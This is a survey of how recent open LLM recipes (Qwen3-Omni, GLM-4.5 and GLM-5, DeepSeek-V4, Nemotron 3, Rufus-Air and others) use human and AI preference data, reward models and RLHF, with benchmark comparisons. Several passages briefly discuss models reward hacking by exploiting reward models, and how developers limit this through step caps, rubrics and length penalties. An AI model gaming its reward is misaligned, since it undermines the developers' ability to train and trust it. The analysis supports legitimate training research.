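*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, September 2025) describes another general stage. Qwen3-Omni accepts text, images, audio and video. Its Thinker component composes the reply, and its Talker component can speak it. The Thinker's final stage of reinforcement learning uses rules for verifiable tasks and an AI judge for the rest, with no human-preference reward model. Qwen3 judges general tasks, and a vision model, Qwen2.5-VL, judges those that depend on images.

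The judge receives a reference answer "where applicable". For a prompt like the tactful email, it may have to rely on its own standard of quality. In Qwen3, a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the standard.

Human preferences could still have influenced the Thinker without any new comparisons. Before reinforcement learning, it learned from the outputs and token probabilities of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B, the two models that went through the general stage with human preference data. The older comparisons may therefore have influenced the responses it imitated. They may also have influenced the scores it later received, because the judge comes from the Qwen3 family too.

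Qwen3-Omni's 30-billion-parameter Instruct version scored 80.6 on Creative Writing v3 and 82.6 on WritingBench. That is higher than Qwen3-235B in non-thinking mode (80.4 and 77.0) but lower than a text-only Qwen3 model of the same size as Omni (86.0 and 85.5). These models differ in far more than their reward, so we can't tell from these scores whether a judge is an adequate substitute for human comparisons.

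The team did train the Talker on preference pairs, using DPO to make speech generation more reliable across languages. It built the pairs from speech samples in many languages but doesn't disclose how many there were or who or what chose the better sample. The pairs concern how a reply sounds, so they don't affect whether the email is tactful.

Omni is a multimodal branch of the Qwen family, so its recipe doesn't show that Alibaba stopped using human comparisons for its main text models.

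### Annotators' comparisons in GLM-4.5

Z.ai's *GLM-4.5* (August 2025) describes annotators who compared model responses and labelled their preferences based on qualities such as instruction-following, safety and factual correctness. Z.ai trained a reward model on these labels and used it in general reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training.

Before that stage, Z.ai had trained separate expert models for reasoning, for tasks that use tools and for general chat. It then combined them by training one model on millions of examples, mostly the experts' responses. It kept only responses that passed a correctness check when questions had objective answers, and used reward models to filter responses to subjective questions. Judgements of quality could therefore also shape GLM-4.5 through this filtering, though Z.ai doesn't specify whether the annotators' labels were used to train those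 reward models too.

Holistic RL is the part of general reinforcement learning that uses the reward model trained on annotators' preferences. It uses about 5,000 prompts, which Z.ai balanced across 139 narrow categories. A language model also evaluates each response using a scoring rubric, with different rubrics for prompts that have an objective answer and prompts that don't. Z.ai combines the human and AI feedback because it considers the combination more reliable than either alone, but it doesn't disclose how much weight each gets.

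Z.ai used the 5,000 prompts to train GLM-4.5 with reinforcement learning. It doesn't disclose how many human preference comparisons it used to train the reward model.

Z.ai's general stage included instruction-following training as well as holistic RL. Z.ai built the instruction-following prompts from 151 types of constraint and scored responses with a combination of fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. When it ran this part alone, scores on a separate instruction-following benchmark rose along with the reward for roughly 1,000 steps, with no clear sign of reward hacking. DeepSeek, by contrast, had limited R1's preference rewards to 400 steps.

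The two results are compatible. A program can check many of Z.ai's constraints, so GLM-4.5 couldn't get a high score just by exploiting a reward model. DeepSeek had no such checks on the prompts its helpfulness model scored. Z.ai's experiment also excluded Holistic RL, where the annotators' preferences mattered most, so it doesn't show how long that training could safely continue.

Another part of the stage penalises faults that nearly everyone dislikes, such as mixed languages, endless repetition and broken formatting. Each appears in under 1% of outputs, so it would rarely come up in training on ordinary prompts. Z.ai therefore collected and trained on prompts that tend to trigger the faults. Like R1's language-consistency reward, the penalties reflect what users want without anyone comparing two responses.

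### From comparing responses to writing them

GLM-5, from February 2026, also has a general stage, after separate stages for reasoning and for agents that write code or search the web. This stage has broader goals than before. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai first tries to remove errors, because a polished response can still mislead the user. It also wants the model to sound empathetic and natural, and to do each kind of task well, from translation to role-play.

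Three kinds of reward serve these goals. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can express. Outcome reward models, which score finished responses, give steady scores and are efficient to run, but they are more prone to reward hacking. Z.ai writes that generative reward models are harder to exploit but their scores vary more.

This variation matters because GRPO rescales scores within each group. Suppose a judge gives two equally tactful drafts 7 and 8, and on another day 8 and 7. In a group of two, GRPO turns either result into advantages of −1 and +1, just as it would scores of 1 and 10, so training favours one of the drafts at random. Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. Z.ai blends a steady but exploitable score with a noisy but more robust one, hoping to limit both weaknesses.

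Tencent deals with exploitation partly by having the judge compare two responses instead of scoring one alone. *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes generative reward models that do this for creative writing, producing AI-labelled preferences during training. Tencent combines these preferences with automatic checks that the response followed the instructions. For factual questions, a different model checks consistency with the answer. The general stage spans 16 topics and uses more than 30 scoring services.

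Z.ai's description of GLM-5's general stage mentions experts who write responses, and no longer mentions annotators who compare them. Z.ai observed that models trained only on model-written responses drift toward a recognisable style, "often verbose, formulaic, or lacking the nuance of skilled human writing", so it added human-written responses as examples of good style. It does not disclose how many there are or how they enter the training.

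A human-written email would count as preference data only if Z.ai paired it with a model's draft and preferred the human version, or if a judge scored drafts by their similarity to it. Otherwise it is an SFT example. Z.ai's phrase "stylistic and qualitative anchors" could describe any of these uses. Z.ai might also have trained its outcome reward models on human comparisons, as it did with GLM-4.5's reward model. So the fact that Z.ai doesn't mention annotators is weak evidence that it stopped collecting comparisons.

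People also contributed to other stages. Z.ai used automatic and human filtering to select role-play examples for SFT, with creativity and expressiveness among the criteria. This selection is a preference judgement, although it produces no preference pairs. Z.ai also worked with outside annotation companies on maths and science problems for the reasoning stage, but this supplied no preferences.

GLM-5's training no longer ends with general reinforcement learning. Z.ai found that training for one goal after another can erode earlier skills, a trade-off the Qwen team accepted for Qwen3. To counter this, Z.ai finishes with a round of distillation that uses checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers. The checkpoint from the general stage can be one of them, which would carry the preferences trained into it over to the final model.

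### How DeepSeek replaced its reward model

DeepSeek used preferences in reinforcement learning before R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, a reward model scored V3's responses to questions with no definite answer, such as requests for creative writing. DeepSeek trained this reward model from V3's SFT checkpoints, on preference data that included both each reward and the reasoning that led to it. DeepSeek hoped that including the reasoning would make the reward model harder to exploit. Since then, the kind of scorer and the point in training where it is used have changed.

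According to the outline that accompanies the Interconnects conversation, V3.2 (December 2025) has six specialist models, an SFT step that combines their skills, and a final mixed run of reinforcement learning. The outline does not list the rewards. DeepSeek kept most of this pipeline for V4, released in April 2026, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that distillation from the specialists "entirely replaced" the mixed stage. DeepSeek now applies reinforcement learning while training each specialist, so V4 has no final general reinforcement learning stage that could use preference data.

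DeepSeek also stopped using conventional reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, it prepares prompts with rubrics, and V4, the model being trained, acts as a generative reward model that reasons about how well its own responses meet the rubric. DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to the judging as well, so that V4's writing and judging improve together. The design is close to Kimi K2's self-critique and has the same risk that the model will miss flaws as a judge that it also missed as a writer.

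DeepSeek contrasts this with traditional RLHF, which it says requires extensive human annotation. It says V4 needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't give a number or specify whether people compared responses, scored them or wrote rubrics.

The contrast with R1 is less sharp, because DeepSeek reported no human labels for R1's 66,000 helpfulness pairs. If V4's small set consists of human judgements of responses, V4 may have used more direct human preference data than R1's helpfulness reward did. The reduction would then be in AI-labelled pairs. DeepSeek describes V4's scoring as "highly robust" but gives no figures with that claim, so it is hard to tell whether the new judge resists reward hacking better than R1's helpfulness model did.

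### How a judge can learn from preference pairs

A generative reward model can use a lot of preference data even when this isn't obvious. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes one way to train such a model. For each prompt, the model writes principles for a good response, critiques the candidate responses against them and gives scores. A program then compares the scores with the known preference, and GRPO rewards the model when they match.

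Suppose annotators preferred a tactful rejection email to a blunt one. The judge might write that a rejection should give a reason and avoid blame, then score the tactful draft 8 and the blunt one 5. The program confirms that the tactful draft scored higher, and training makes that reasoning more likely. If the judge had scored the blunt draft higher, training would have made its reasoning less likely.

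The training works like RLVR, with an automatic check against a stored answer, but that answer is somebody's preference. The researchers note that any preference dataset can supply the signal. They also found that, on some prompts, untrained judges almost never reached the correct verdict, even after repeated attempts within a limited budget. On those prompts, the labels contain information that the judge couldn't have produced.

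A developer could therefore truthfully report that it used no conventional reward model and no DPO stage, yet still depend on thousands of comparisons to train its judge. *DeepSeek-V4* does not specify what counts as a correct judgement while the judge is being trained.

In the Interconnects conversation, Nathan Lambert guesses that leading recipes still contain some human preference data but that synthetic data plays a much bigger role. The published recipes are consistent with this guess but don't confirm it. R1, included in the table for comparison, is the only model there with a published count of pairs.

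| Model | Date | Where preferences enter | Labeller | Amount | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Last 400 steps of the final stage | DeepSeek-V3 | 66,000 pairs | Count, judging instructions and filtering |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 (report in May) | Choice of SFT data; final general stage | Checklists for SFT; people for the reward model | Not disclosed | Source of the labels, without details |
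| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | Choice of SFT data; final general stage | Annotators, plus a language model with rubrics | Comparisons not disclosed; about 5,000 prompts in Holistic RL | Annotators' criteria and prompt categories |
| Qwen3-Omni | September 2025 | Final general stage; DPO for speech | Qwen3 and Qwen2.5-VL; not disclosed for speech | Not disclosed | Names of the judges |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Choice of SFT data; general stage before final distillation | People for some SFT data; reward models in the general stage | Not disclosed | Types of reward and use of human-written responses |
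| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Training of specialists before distillation | The model itself, with rubrics and some human annotations | "Minimal" human annotations; no number | General method |

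## What does an RLHF stage add after verifiable rewards?

An RLHF stage after verifiable rewards raises scores for chat and especially for creative writing, and changes reasoning scores little. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, reporting scores for the Amazon model of the same name just before and just after a final RLHF stage. On Arena-Hard v2, the model gained 6.0 points on hard prompts and 14.4 on creative writing. But an AI judge gave these scores, and nobody has reported whether people see the same improvement.

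NVIDIA has used both RLHF and RLVR to train several of its open Nemotron models, and it explains the method in more detail than most developers do. But its main results tables for Nemotron 3 Nano and Super cover only the finished models, so they don't show how much RLHF contributed.

### NVIDIA's human comparisons

*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human preference records that NVIDIA collected before R1. NVIDIA used it to train a reward model that scores each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Because verbosity has its own score, a developer can tell a helpful response from one that is merely long.

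After R1, NVIDIA released a larger human-annotated dataset, HelpSteer3, which covers more tasks and languages. Chang and colleagues count 38,459 pairs in it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes reward models built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and on a 49-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron family. NVIDIA trained conventional Bradley–Terry models for only one pass over the data, because they overfit after that, and used GRPO to train generative reward models.

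NVIDIA later used HelpSteer3 for both Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super, so it kept using human preferences as it expanded RLVR.

### How Nemotron 3 Nano turns comparisons into rewards

NVIDIA trained Nano, a December 2025 model with about 30 billion parameters, using SFT, then RLVR, then RLHF, then RLVR again (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). The RLVR environments contain about 350,000 tasks in total.

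For the RLHF stage, NVIDIA trained Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model nearly eight times Nano's size, as a generative reward model. The training data combined HelpSteer3, some of the human votes from Chatbot Arena and a synthetic safety set. Given a conversation and two responses, the reward model generates an analysis of each response's strengths and weaknesses. It then rates each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and compares the two on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

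NVIDIA trained it with GRPO to reproduce the recorded judgements. Its reward was

$$R = -10\,I - |p_1-g_1| - |p_2-g_2| - |p_r-g_r|$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted helpfulness scores, $p_r$ is the predicted ranking, and the $g$ terms are the recorded values. $I$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data gives the tactful email a 4, the blunt one a 2, and the pair a ranking of 2. A reward model that predicts 5, 2 and 1 earns −2, while a perfect prediction earns 0. Picking the right winner isn't enough, because the reward also depends on how much better the winner is.

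NVIDIA then trained Nano on the same prompts, with 16 responses to each. It arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one with the next, which takes 16 comparisons per prompt instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response is compared twice, once in first position and once in second, and its base reward is the average of its two scores. If two responses tie on helpfulness, the ranking breaks the tie.

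During training, Nano's responses quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the reward model never sees, so NVIDIA doesn't regard it as reward hacking. It compares the effect to a reasoning model spending more computation to earn a better reward. But chat prompts rarely need long reasoning, so NVIDIA added a length adjustment:

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,(w_i - \bar w), \qquad w_i = 1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

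Here $\ell_i$ is the length of the response's reasoning, $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the minimum and maximum lengths in the group, and $\bar w$ is the group's average weight. NVIDIA applies the same adjustment to the length of the final answer. The invented example below uses four drafts of the tactful email and omits the answer-length adjustment.

| Draft | Scores in its two comparisons | Base reward | Reasoning tokens | Length adjustment | Reward |
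|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 5 | 4.50 | 800 | −0.25 | 4.25 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 3.50 | 200 | +0.25 | 3.75 |
| C | 2 and 3.5 | 2.75 | 400 | +0.08 | 2.83 |
| D | 2.5 and 2 | 2.25 | 600 | −0.08 | 2.17 |

Draft A still wins despite its long reasoning, because the adjustment is small compared with the differences in quality. NVIDIA also adds a bonus of 0.5 for the shortest reasoning and another for the shortest answer, but only if the response's base reward is in roughly the top fifth of the group. Draft B has the shortest reasoning, but its base reward is too low to earn the bonus. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

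In the circle, the reward model never compares A with C, or B with D, so a draft's score can depend on which neighbours it gets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from another NVIDIA project, reuses Nano's RLHF data and its method of building the reward model but compares every pair. The project ran RLHF only in thinking mode. The paper also warns of a performance drop during this stage so large that the model can't fully recover its gains from earlier RLVR, so a badly configured RLHF stage can do lasting damage.

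In the *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Technical Report*, NVIDIA says it used RLHF to improve results on "key chat benchmarks". The finished Nano scored 72.1 on Arena-Hard v2's hard prompts and 63.2 on creative writing. Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 49.6 and 66.0. We can't isolate RLHF's contribution from these scores, because the two models differ in many other ways and Nano went through more RLVR after RLHF.

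NVIDIA gives before-and-after figures for a different use of preferences. According to *Stage 2*, its guide to Nano's reinforcement learning, DPO cut the rate of hallucinated tool use from 8.33% to 0.7%, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 80.88% to 84.58%. As in Ai2's experiments, training on preferences improved more than style.

### Did Nemotron 3 Super gain a lot from RLHF?

In the Interconnects conversation, Finbarr Timbers says NVIDIA saw "pretty massive gains" from the RLHF stage of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. The results table in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) compares the finished model with two competitors but has no column for the checkpoint before RLHF, so it can't confirm or contradict his claim.

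| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 90.3 |
| Multi-Challenge | 55.2 | 61.5 | 58.3 |
| IFBench | 72.6 | 73.8 | 68.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 92.5 |

Multi-Challenge tests whether a model tracks instructions and context over a long conversation. Super's chat scores are respectable but not outstanding. RLHF could still have produced large gains if the earlier checkpoint was weak.

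Even scores from before and after the RLHF stage would not show the full effect of preference training on Super. NVIDIA trained the model with RLVR in 21 environments, then with reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, and finally with RLHF. Unlike with Nano, it also used the preference reward model throughout the RLVR stage, so the comparison would measure only what further training added.

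Super's reward model again started from Qwen3-235B. Its training data included HelpSteer3, Chatbot Arena votes and newer human preference data, but NVIDIA doesn't say how many new comparisons it collected. NVIDIA trained the reward model to follow written principles, which let the company specify how Super should behave on matters such as safety and its own identity. NVIDIA's training guide, *Nemotron 3 Super*, describes the final stage as RLHF with a length penalty to reduce verbosity.

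NVIDIA kept RLHF for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model from June 2026, but no longer made it the final training step. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a pipeline that mixes RLVR, RLHF and distillation from specialised teachers. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* says distillation came last, and lists a generative reward model "used for RLHF" among the released checkpoints. Any change in scores across the distillation step would therefore reflect everything the teachers had learned, not just preferences. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes further training of a newer NVIDIA model.

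### Why Rufus-Air ends with RLHF

Rufus-Air starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained model from Z.ai with 106 billion parameters. After SFT, Amazon trained it with reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction-following, and then on general, coding and search tasks that require tools. RLHF was the final stage. Amazon used existing public data and collected no new human annotations.

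Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit the reward. Maths and coding checks came first. The preference reward came last because it is the easiest to exploit, and a late stage gives the model less time to learn how. DeepSeek limited R1's preference rewards to 400 steps for the same reason. But Amazon used an AI judge with a rubric early on, for instruction-following, because the model was already close to the desired behaviour and had little room to exploit the judge.

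Amazon added RLHF to Rufus-Air's training because the model's final answers had grown longer during SFT and reinforcement learning without becoming correspondingly more useful, and because no earlier stage explicitly checked whether an answer was harmful or incoherent.

The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model. Chang and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning to DPO on a fixed set of pairs because reinforcement learning keeps the data on-policy. The recorded responses in the dataset they eventually chose average fewer than 80 tokens and are probably very different from anything Rufus-Air would write.

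The argument is reasonable, but Amazon doesn't report an experiment that tests it. A fairer alternative would be to sample new responses from Rufus-Air, score them with the Skywork model, and pair the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for DPO. Those pairs would be on-policy at the start of training but would become outdated as the model changed.

### Choosing among three preference datasets

Amazon considered three public collections of human preferences as sources of prompts: Arena Human Preference, from Chatbot Arena; HH-RLHF, a 2022 Anthropic collection aimed at helpful and harmless responses; and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. Amazon removed pairs with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses and scored the rest with the Skywork model.

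| Dataset | Original pairs | Valid pairs | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Tokens, chosen | Tokens, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 | 624 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 | 373 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 | 73 |

On these figures, HelpSteer3 looks like the best choice. The Skywork model's scores for HelpSteer3's chosen and rejected responses differ by 6.65 points on average, a larger gap than in either of the other datasets. The negative scores for HH-RLHF don't rule it out, because the scores are only relative.

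Amazon chose HH-RLHF after trying the data in training. With HelpSteer3's prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. Chang and colleagues conclude that these broader, more complex prompts were too difficult for the reward model to score reliably. They found the same problem with instruction-following and tool-use prompts, because the reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met complicated constraints. HH-RLHF also hurt performance at first, particularly in coding and instruction-following, so they filtered it.

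They publish no scores from these trials, so the size of each effect is unknown. They also don't explain why they passed over the Arena data.

NVIDIA used HelpSteer3 for RLHF on both Nano and Super, so the dataset can be suitable for this purpose. But NVIDIA's reward model was about 30 times the size of Amazon's and had been trained on HelpSteer3. A prompt is useful for RLHF only if the reward model can judge new responses to it, and a small general-purpose reward model may be able to do this only for simpler prompts.

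Amazon used only the prompts from HH-RLHF to train Rufus-Air, not the recorded responses or human labels. The Skywork reward model scored all of Rufus-Air's responses. Any preferences Rufus-Air learned during this stage therefore came through the reward model, whose training data is counted under a different developer.

Amazon released the checkpoint from iteration 29, which was probably trained on only a fraction of the prompts. If each iteration used 256, as in the reasoning and instruction-following stages, the model was trained on about 7,400, or a tenth of the total.

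### What the length penalty corrects

The penalty lowers a response's score linearly once the response exceeds a length limit. It is meant to reverse the growth in answer length during the earlier stages. It also makes it harder for Rufus-Air to gain from padding that the reward model happens to rate highly.

Amazon applies the length penalty only when the Skywork score is positive, so it discourages wordiness only in good responses. For example, if a long, helpful version of the tactful email scores 8, the penalty might reduce this to 6, and a shorter version that scores 7 would win. A version that scores −3 keeps that score however long it is.

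This exception could matter on HH-RLHF's prompts, because even its chosen responses score below zero on average. Rufus-Air's responses are probably much better, so more of them should score above zero. Chang and colleagues plot the average length during training but don't give a figure for the overall change.

NVIDIA's method instead compares lengths within each group, so a difficult question that needs a long answer doesn't put every response at a disadvantage. It also covers the reasoning, whereas Amazon was concerned with the length of the final answer.

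### What changed during Rufus-Air's RLHF stage

The last three benchmarks in the table cover search and difficult factual questions. Amazon ran them after the search stage and again on the finished model, with only RLHF in between.

| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 | +6.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 | +14.4 |
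| IFBench | 80.0 | 80.7 | +0.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0 | 83.8 | −1.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| BrowseComp | 37.2 | 37.1 | −0.1 |
| Seal-0 | 54.0 | 51.4 | −2.6 |
| HLE-Verified | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 |

The Arena-Hard gains are probably too large to be noise. NVIDIA's compressed versions of Nemotron 3 Super scored about two points higher on that benchmark than the original, but compression shouldn't improve a model, so a difference of that size is probably noise. The drop on AIME 2024 equals less than one of the test's 30 problems.

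The largest drop was on Seal-0, a set of questions for which searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. Chang and colleagues don't attribute the drop to a particular stage, but unless it is measurement noise, only RLHF could have caused it. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, also fell, from 67.8 to 65.6, but that change spans both the search stage and RLHF, so it is unclear which was responsible.

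Amazon also ran Arena-Hard v2 on three other models, including two that share Rufus-Air's base model, GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3.

| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 55.0 | 60.3 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 74.5 | 61.5 |
| Rufus-Air before RLHF | 83.1 | 38.6 |
| Rufus-Air after RLHF | 89.1 | 53.0 |

Before RLHF, Rufus-Air already had the highest score from the judge on hard prompts but the lowest on creative writing. About four-fifths of its final lead over GLM-4.5-Air on hard prompts existed before Amazon used a preference reward. RLHF helped most with creative writing, where it closed about two-thirds of the gap.

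Rufus-Air still trails GLM-4.5-Air and Nemotron 3 Super on creative writing. NVIDIA used recently collected human comparisons for Super, and Z.ai used annotators' comparisons in the GLM-4.5 recipe. This could mean new human data helps with writing, but the three models also differ in their SFT data, reward models and amount of training. Chang and colleagues say they haven't tried a reward model tuned for style.

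### Would people prefer the new responses?

As with R1, the chat gains could be partly circular. If the preference reward model and the AI judge both favour confident wording, neat formatting or extra detail, RLHF can raise the benchmark score even when people find the responses no better.

NVIDIA trained the reward models for Nano and Super partly on votes from Chatbot Arena, which is also where Arena-Hard v2 gets its prompts. Both models therefore learned from judgements about the kind of request that Arena-Hard v2 tests. Because the votes came from people, a better score may reflect a real improvement for Arena's users, but it is weaker evidence of improvement for everyone else.

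Rufus-Air's training reward and test overlap less. Amazon took its training prompts from HH-RLHF, used Skywork's reward model and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge the benchmark. The length penalty also counters the bias towards long responses that reward models and AI judges often share. However, Amazon used the Skywork model to score responses to Arena-Hard prompts every five steps. If those scores influenced the choice of iteration 29, the final result would be somewhat too favourable.

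Amazon used only one judge per benchmark, so its scores could reflect the quirks of a single model. Nemotron 3 Super allows a rough check. It scored 74.5 in Amazon's tests with Claude and 73.9 in NVIDIA's tests, which follow the set-up that used GPT-4.1 as the judge for Nano. The two judges seem to score Super similarly overall, but they could still share a bias.

Amazon's evaluation of Rufus-Air includes no benchmark in which people compare its responses, and NVIDIA's results tables for Nano and Super include no such test either. Amazon's benchmarks also don't measure harmful content, although reducing it was one of Amazon's reasons for adding the RLHF stage. Amazon could run a test like OpenAI's for InstructGPT by having labellers compare responses from Rufus-Air's checkpoints before and after RLHF, without telling them which is which.

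## Which open recipes report no preference data, and what do they inherit?

Five open recipes from 2025 report only verifiable rewards, with or without SFT: Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, Mistral's Magistral, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 and Ai2's Olmo 3 RL-Zero. They are the best evidence that developers can do without preference data, at least for maths and coding. There is less evidence for chat, and it is more mixed. Four of the five started from an already tuned model or trained on other models' responses, so they may have inherited preferences indirectly.

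*MiMo* (2025), *Magistral* (2025) and *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describe the data for their own models. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's data, and Ettinger and colleagues describe RL-Zero.

| Model | Starting checkpoint | SFT data | Reinforcement learning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | Xiaomi's own base model | About 500,000 examples, later 6 million | 100,000 maths and 30,000 coding problems |
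| Magistral Medium | Mistral Medium 3 Instruct | None | 38,000 maths and 35,000 coding problems |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Phi-4 | Over 1.4 million prompts with responses | About 6,000 maths problems |
| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | About 6.2 million examples | About 73,000 problems in maths, coding, science, logic and web search, plus software engineering tasks |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero 7B | Olmo 3 Base 7B | None | Maths, coding, instruction-following and general prompts |

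Some of these recipes use AI judges for tasks that don't involve preferences. When a rule marks one of INTELLECT-3's maths answers wrong, a small model compares it with the reference answer in case the rule missed a match. Microsoft had language models rate how many reasoning steps each prompt requires, and used the ratings to help choose prompts, not responses.

### Maths and coding without preference pairs

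Xiaomi rewarded MiMo only for correct answers, with partial credit for coding solutions that pass some of the tests. Mistral's reward also depends on format, language and length. A response in the wrong format gets zero. One in the right format gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct and 0.1 if it keeps to one language, for a maximum of 1.1. Responses close to the length limit lose up to 0.1.

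These rewards produced large gains:

| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | LiveCodeBench v5 before | LiveCodeBench v5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, starting from the base model | 32.9 | 56.4 | 32.9 | 49.1 |
| MiMo-7B, starting from the SFT model | 58.7 | 68.2 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| Magistral Medium | 26.8 | 73.6 | 29.1 | 59.4 |

A later version of MiMo-7B, with more SFT data and a higher limit on response length, reached 80.1 on AIME 2024. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 in Prime Intellect's tests, ahead of the original R1's 79.8.

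Mistral's and Xiaomi's models mixed languages while reasoning, so both companies tried to turn users' preference for a single language into a rule. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and used a classifier to check that the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. This nearly eliminated the mixing. Xiaomi penalised mixed language directly and had less success. Chinese characters in an English response are easy to detect, but a Chinese response can contain English words because it includes code or equations. Xiaomi also found that the penalty could encourage the model to answer everything in English. A rule can replace human judgement only if a program can measure what people want, which was hard even for this preference.

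### How well do these models chat?

MiMo-7B-RL far outscored GPT-4o on math (68.2 to 9.3 on AIME 2024) but trailed it on instruction following (61.0 to 84.3 on IF-Eval). GPT-4o is presumably much larger, so missing preference data isn't the only cause of the IF-Eval gap. IF-Eval also tests constraints that a program can check, so Xiaomi could have added such constraints to the verifiable rewards without preference data.

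AlignBench, where GPT-4.1 scores response quality, comes closer to testing chat. Reinforcement learning on maths and code raised MiMo's score from 6.7 to 6.9. Expanding the SFT data from 500,000 to 6 million examples raised it from 6.7 to 7.1, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 7.4. More SFT data therefore improved chat somewhat more than verifiable rewards did.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus improved much more. Abdin and colleagues report that it beat Phi-4 by 22 points on IF-Eval, 10 on Arena-Hard and more than 50 on maths benchmarks. Of the five results, this one best supports the view that chat quality can improve without new preference pairs. The model's reinforcement learning used only maths, so most of the chat gain probably came from SFT on responses written by OpenAI's o3-mini.

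Outside reasoning, Magistral Medium's reported scores barely changed. Its IF-Eval score went from 86.8 to 87.4, and its score on Mistral's own function-calling test went from 87.2 to 87.4. The scores held up even though Mistral had removed the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which left nothing in the objective to preserve those skills. Mistral used a corrected version of IF-Eval, so its scores on that test aren't comparable with MiMo's. The benchmarks it lists for Magistral cover maths, coding and science, but not open-ended chat.

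INTELLECT-3 offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because Z.ai post-trained the same base model as GLM-4.5-Air, and the GLM-4.5 recipe includes human preference comparisons. In Prime Intellect's own results, which cover only reasoning and knowledge, INTELLECT-3 beats GLM-4.5-Air on all six benchmarks. Chang and colleagues at Amazon tested both models in a single set-up and got a more mixed picture:

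| Benchmark | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 59.6 | 70.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| GPQA | 73.9 | 72.4 |
| Multi-Challenge | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| IF-Eval | 83.0 | 79.5 |
| IFBench | 33.6 | 29.3 |

The two models also tie on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, but GLM-4.5-Air leads by 14.9 points on creative writing. One would expect missing preference data to hurt creative writing, since no program can check whether a story is good. Rufus-Air was also weak at creative writing until its RLHF stage.

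The SFT data could explain the gap just as well. General chat and instruction-following make up about 16% of INTELLECT-3's SFT examples but only 4% of the tokens, because reasoning traces are much longer. A model trained on relatively little ordinary conversation might write worse stories regardless of how its developer chose the rewards.

### What was already in the starting checkpoint?

Magistral's good IF-Eval score mostly reflects Mistral's earlier work. Its starting checkpoint was an instruct model that could already follow instructions and call functions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained with similar rewards but from a base model, scored 46.6 on the public version of the test. *Magistral* doesn't explain how Mistral tuned the instruct model, so that tuning may or may not have used preference data.

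Phi-4-reasoning was also built on a finished assistant, Phi-4, which Microsoft had already trained with DPO. Phi-4-reasoning adds no preference pairs only because Microsoft had already used them to train Phi-4.

This route doesn't apply to MiMo-7B and INTELLECT-3, which start from base models, but both then go through SFT on other models' responses. Olmo 3 RL-Zero is the cleanest of the five because it has no SFT stage and Ai2 also published the data for every stage of pretraining.

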